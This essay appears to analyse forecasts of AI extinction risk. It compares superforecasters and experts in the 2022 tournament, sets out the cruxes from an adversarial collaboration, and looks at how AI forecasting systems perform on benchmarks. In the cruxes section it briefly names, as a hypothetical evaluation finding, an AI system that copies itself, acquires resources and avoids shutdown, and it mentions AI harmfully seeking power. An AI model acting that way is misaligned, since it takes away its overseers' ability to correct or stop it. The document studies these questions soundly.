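Most of this disagreement, however, is about what would happen after AGI arrives, not how fast AI progresses. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%, so the experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. Benchmark results don't bear directly on this remaining gap.

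If past technologies are a poor guide, that weakens the case for 0.38%, but it doesn't make 3% any more likely to be right than 10% or 0.1%.

AI's newness also doesn't seem to be the main reason the experts are more worried. Participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for nuclear war and biological threats too. Another reader of the institute's announcement calculated that the experts' estimate of the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100, 0.55%, was about 7.4 times the superforecasters' 0.074%. The ratio for AI is 7.9. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, so the two groups may differ more in how fragile they think humanity is than in what they know about AI.

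### A check that doesn't require waiting

Long-range forecasts should at least be consistent with each other. If the risk of nuclear war stays at 1% a year, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Tetlock and colleagues found that most people raised their estimates too little as the period grew longer. The nuclear experts came closest to the correct formula, but their lead was not statistically significant.

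Neither group did well on a similar check in the survey after the 2022 tournament. Hadshar reports that participants estimated the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, which the survey defined as the world economy growing by more than 15% in a year. They also forecast the chance of the same growth by 2100, which can't be lower. Yet the superforecasters' medians were 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100, and the AI experts' were 15% and 5%. The experts' answers were further apart, but their group was small. Some people in both groups evidently didn't base their answers on one settled view of the future, so it would be unwise to put much weight on the exact figures of 3% and 0.38%.

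### What the answers in 2030 could show

Several of the tournament's remaining questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts put the probability at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%, so a "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. However, the answer depends on one philosopher's opinion.

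Another question was when a single AI system will meet four criteria, which include passing a two-hour test in which judges try to tell it from a person and learning the video game Montezuma's Revenge from no more than 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median date was 2060, with a 90% range starting in 2035. The nine AI experts who answered had a median of 2046, with a range starting in 2029. If a system meets all four criteria by the end of 2030, the date will be inside the experts' range and outside the superforecasters'.

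Other questions are about the share of people in rich countries who work or look for work, US spending on computer research, and the share of the US economy that comes from software and information services. The answers could show whether AI is changing society as fast as it improves on tests.

An early arrival of AGI would show that the experts were right about timing, but it would not bring the two groups' estimates of extinction risk closer together. If participants updated as they said they would when asked after the tournament, the superforecasters' estimate would rise to about 1% and the experts' to about 6%, widening the gap from less than two percentage points to about five.

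The institute also plans to compare each participant's accuracy on questions about 2024, 2030 and 2050. If the people who were most accurate about 2024 are also most accurate about 2030, that will be some reason to prefer their forecasts for 2050. If not, short-term accuracy won't have predicted accuracy even eight years ahead, and it would be hard to justify using it to choose between forecasts for 2100.

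## What happens when experts and forecasters work together?

In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters mostly did not move closer together after discussing the questions. Experts know more about AI, and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities, so the two groups should be able to correct each other's mistakes. The organisers designed the tournament partly to test this. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Ezra Karger recalled hoping that discussion would bring the groups closer together.

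### Four months of argument

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts without seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, with experts from all fields mixed together. Next, the organisers merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own. Participants wrote more than five million words to explain their forecasts. Teammates voted on who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes, though a useful comment did not necessarily change an opponent's mind.

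Before the discussions, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had shrunk from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' estimate was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. The superforecasters had also lowered their estimate slightly, so the experts hadn't persuaded them that the risk was higher. Karger warned that the change is statistically significant only if the forecasts are treated as independent, and that news about AI safety during those months may have reassured the experts.

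Karger read the discussions as they happened and found some excellent and others childish. In one kind of exchange, an expert would cite a risk estimate from a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence. People changed their minds more readily when someone pointed out a fact they had overlooked.

One superforecaster complained afterwards that they hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and suspected that most of the changes in forecasts were "the blind leading the blind". This participant also said that many superforecasters thought recent progress in AI was hype, like earlier booms, and wouldn't look closely enough to see why someone might disagree. The organisers had recruited 32 AI experts, some of them well published. But the AI experts shared teams with experts from other fields, and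 about half of all the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so some teams may well have had nobody who had trained a large model.

Others blamed the format. The two sides had been forecasting for months before they met, and posting in the discussions was optional. One participant kept wishing for video calls instead of comment threads. Another wondered whether the early stages had made people too loyal to their original teams.

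The superforecasters and experts differed eightfold in their estimates of the risk from AI, but they agreed more about where to direct extra resources. Hadshar reports that when participants were asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, between the various threats to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters ranked nuclear war above AI only when they imagined dividing $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these threats, and then only in the survey after the tournament.

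### Looking for questions that would change minds

If fatigue and comment threads were the main problem, a smaller project with more conversation should have done better. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran one as an adversarial collaboration, a study that people who disagree carry out together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who weren't spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had given low estimates in the tournament. The worried participants were all experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other people in effective altruism had recommended them.

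Participants in the project estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among worried participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics. Little of this small change came from the discussions. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4.

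Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that the sceptics and the worried participants hadn't simply misunderstood each other, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. However, the organisers had picked people with extreme views, who may be harder to persuade than most.

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change their views on the risk of catastrophe. They looked mostly for questions that would be answered by 2030. For each question, they estimated the probability of a "yes" and how high they would consider the risk after a "yes" and after a "no". The organisers used these estimates to rank the questions by how much each person would learn from the answer, and by how much the answer would bring two people's views closer together.

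A question can place very high in one ranking and low in the other. Rosenberg and colleagues give figures for a worried person and a sceptic who have each found a fairly informative question. Suppose they have found the same question and both think a "yes" has a 20% chance.

| | Risk estimate now | After a "yes" | After a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried person | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
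| Gap | 24 points | 2.8 points | 29.3 points |

A "yes" would nearly end the disagreement, but a "no" would make it worse. On average, the gap after the answer would be

0.2 × 2.8 + 0.8 × 29.3 = 24 points

which is exactly where it began. The same happens with any such question, because a consistent forecaster can't expect to move in a particular direction. Anyone who did expect that should have moved already. Two people who agree on how likely an event is therefore can't expect its outcome to bring them closer, however much each would learn from it. To expect convergence, they must also disagree about whether the event will happen.

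### Which cruxes came top?

The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger said the sceptics put the chance of this at about 1%, but such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. If nobody found such abilities by 2030, the worried group would become less worried. For the median pair of participants, the expected gap would fall from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

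The groups' other cruxes mostly differed. The worried participants would learn most from progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A war of at least a year between major powers would also change their estimates, perhaps because governments at war would race to build AI. The sceptics would change their estimates if they saw new lethal technologies or an AI system harmfully seeking power. They gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations. Both groups would also learn a lot if people they respect changed their minds.

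Progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term effects on the economy were not strong cruxes, although forecasters argue about them a great deal.

Most of the project's questions run until 2030. The METR question could resolve "yes" sooner, but it can't resolve "no" before the deadline. By then, several answers may support the same conclusion and together change people's views more than any single answer would. Asking participants about every combination of answers was impossible, because 30 yes-or-no questions have more than a billion.

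Participants may also be wrong about how they will react. Karger knew of no good data on whether people can predict this, but the biosecurity surveys showed little sign that forecasters had raised their estimates as much as they had said they would.

### What still divided the groups

Both groups expected very capable AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But the groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. Rosenberg and colleagues found a median answer of 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the worried group.

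The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives miserable within the next thousand years. These estimates are much closer than the two groups' estimates for 2100, which differed more than a hundredfold. But the thousand-year question also covered more kinds of harm, so one can't tell how much of the agreement comes from the longer period.

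The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. No event before 2030 is likely to show which starting point fits AI better. The two groups also disagreed about whether to trust arguments with many steps. Several sceptics objected to being called sceptics, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

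### A new kind of participant

Such panels can now include AI forecasting systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems became statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on that benchmark in July 2026. The leading system, Cassi AI's, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several language models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%, so a real difference is harder to rule out.

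Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters, who answered in 2024, worked largely alone and barely updated their answers. The objection is reasonable, because teamwork was part of what made superforecasters accurate.

A more serious problem is that half of the benchmark's questions come from prediction sites, where participants can see the crowd's forecasts. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous author, calculated in *The Copier Line* that repeating the crowd's probability would score about 71 on these questions. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the crowd's forecast, and none clearly did better once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. Without the crowd's forecast, the institute's own simple test models scored 51.5, hardly better than answering 50% every time. The best systems would surely do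 better than that, but a new question about AI often has no crowd forecast to start from.

Metaculus runs a fairer contest, in which ten professional forecasters can see and discuss each other's forecasts while the AI systems can't. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best systems by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. On a yes-or-no question, the score is

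100 × ln(systems' probability for the outcome / professionals' probability for the outcome)

so a lead of 0.26 points is like giving the correct answer 50.13% when the systems give it 50%. In spring 2025, the professionals' lead was about 20 points, equivalent to 61% against 50%. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual system this summer. A team of all 274 systems did much worse than the top ten, trailing the professionals by 12 points, so adding more systems to a panel doesn't automatically help.

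*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in August in a Metaculus contest open to everyone. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of these systems, but had argued a year earlier that such systems couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

### What the contests leave untested

These contests mainly cover politics, economics, sport and other news, with AI as one subject among many. AI progress seems to be harder for the systems to forecast, as it has been for people. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) lists several failures to predict it. For example, top human and AI forecasters said in summer 2026 that AI had only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. AI solved one in September, which gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.90.

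The systems may have inherited their caution. Metaculus tells its own test systems that good forecasters give extra weight to things staying as they are, because the world usually changes slowly. This is sensible advice for most news questions, but the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration started from the same assumption. The systems may share other mistakes too. In spring 2026, the ten most successful makers who answered a Metaculus survey all used recent versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, and nine used the same version, so their systems' forecasts are less independent than those of ten people would be.

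AI systems are also weak on conditional questions, such as how likely a catastrophe is if METR finds a certain ability. According to Alexander, the institute tested AI systems on these questions about a year ago, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Researchers there think the systems have improved but are still behind top superforecasters, and they expect better measurements within months.

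Policymakers usually want to know what effect a policy would have, which is even harder to forecast. Suppose countries with strict AI laws have more AI accidents. The laws may have caused the accidents, or governments may have passed the laws because they expected accidents. A forecast of accidents "if the law passes" doesn't separate these two explanations. The institute is studying this problem with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Unlike in the real world, researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

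The contests also do not measure accuracy over long horizons. The questions in Metaculus's spring contest were all about events between January and May 2026. AI systems have no better record than people do at forecasting as far ahead as 2100.

### A division of labour

Outside AI, combining knowledge of a field with forecasting experience seems to have helped a little, both in the social scientists' teams and in the infectious disease project. Neither study tested how to divide the work between experts and forecasters, but the evidence on each group's strengths suggests a way to do so.

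| Job | Who does it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Write the question and define the outcome | Experts, with an experienced question writer | Untested |
| Report the current state of the technology | Experts, after testing the latest models | Indirect |
| Work out a simple baseline and show it to everyone | Organisers or an AI system | Baselines often match people; the effect of showing them is less clear |
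| Give a probability, alone | Generalists, AI systems and experts | Good on short-range questions, but not for AI systems on AI progress |
| Discuss the differences | Everyone | Helped in geopolitics; changed few minds about AI risk |
| Combine the forecasts | Organisers, usually by taking the median | Well tested |

For the question about driverless cars, an expert would first settle what counts as a ride-hailing trip and report how many cars each company runs and plans to add. The organisers would extend the recent trend. Generalists and AI systems would then estimate how often companies meet such plans and how quickly cities have approved similar services.

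Outdated information contributed to some of the largest errors, including the biology experts' dates and the AI Digest revenue forecast. LEAP's background figures may have helped its superforecasters match its experts, but LEAP did not assign the figures at random, so it is hard to be sure.

People or systems that see a baseline may not use it well. The institute's test models improved from 51.5 to 68.1 when they saw the crowd's probability, according to Dominus, but they would have scored higher by copying it. Organisers should therefore ask anyone who departs from the baseline to explain why, and track whether those departures improve accuracy.

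Generalists and AI systems shouldn't be the only ones giving probabilities. The experts' forecasts were closer on all four AI results in the 2022 tournament, and using experts only as a source of facts would have lost that advantage. Experts should write down their own forecasts before any discussion, as the tournament's participants did. Those forecasts also make it possible to check later whether working together improved accuracy.

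No one seems to have tested the whole arrangement on questions about AI. An organiser could do so by recruiting experts and generalists, assigning them at random to work separately or together, and giving everyone the same briefing and baseline. Some of the groups whose members work separately would need to include both experts and generalists, or the test couldn't distinguish the benefit of discussion from the benefit of averaging different opinions. If averaging alone did as well, organisers could skip the four months of discussion and ask more questions instead.
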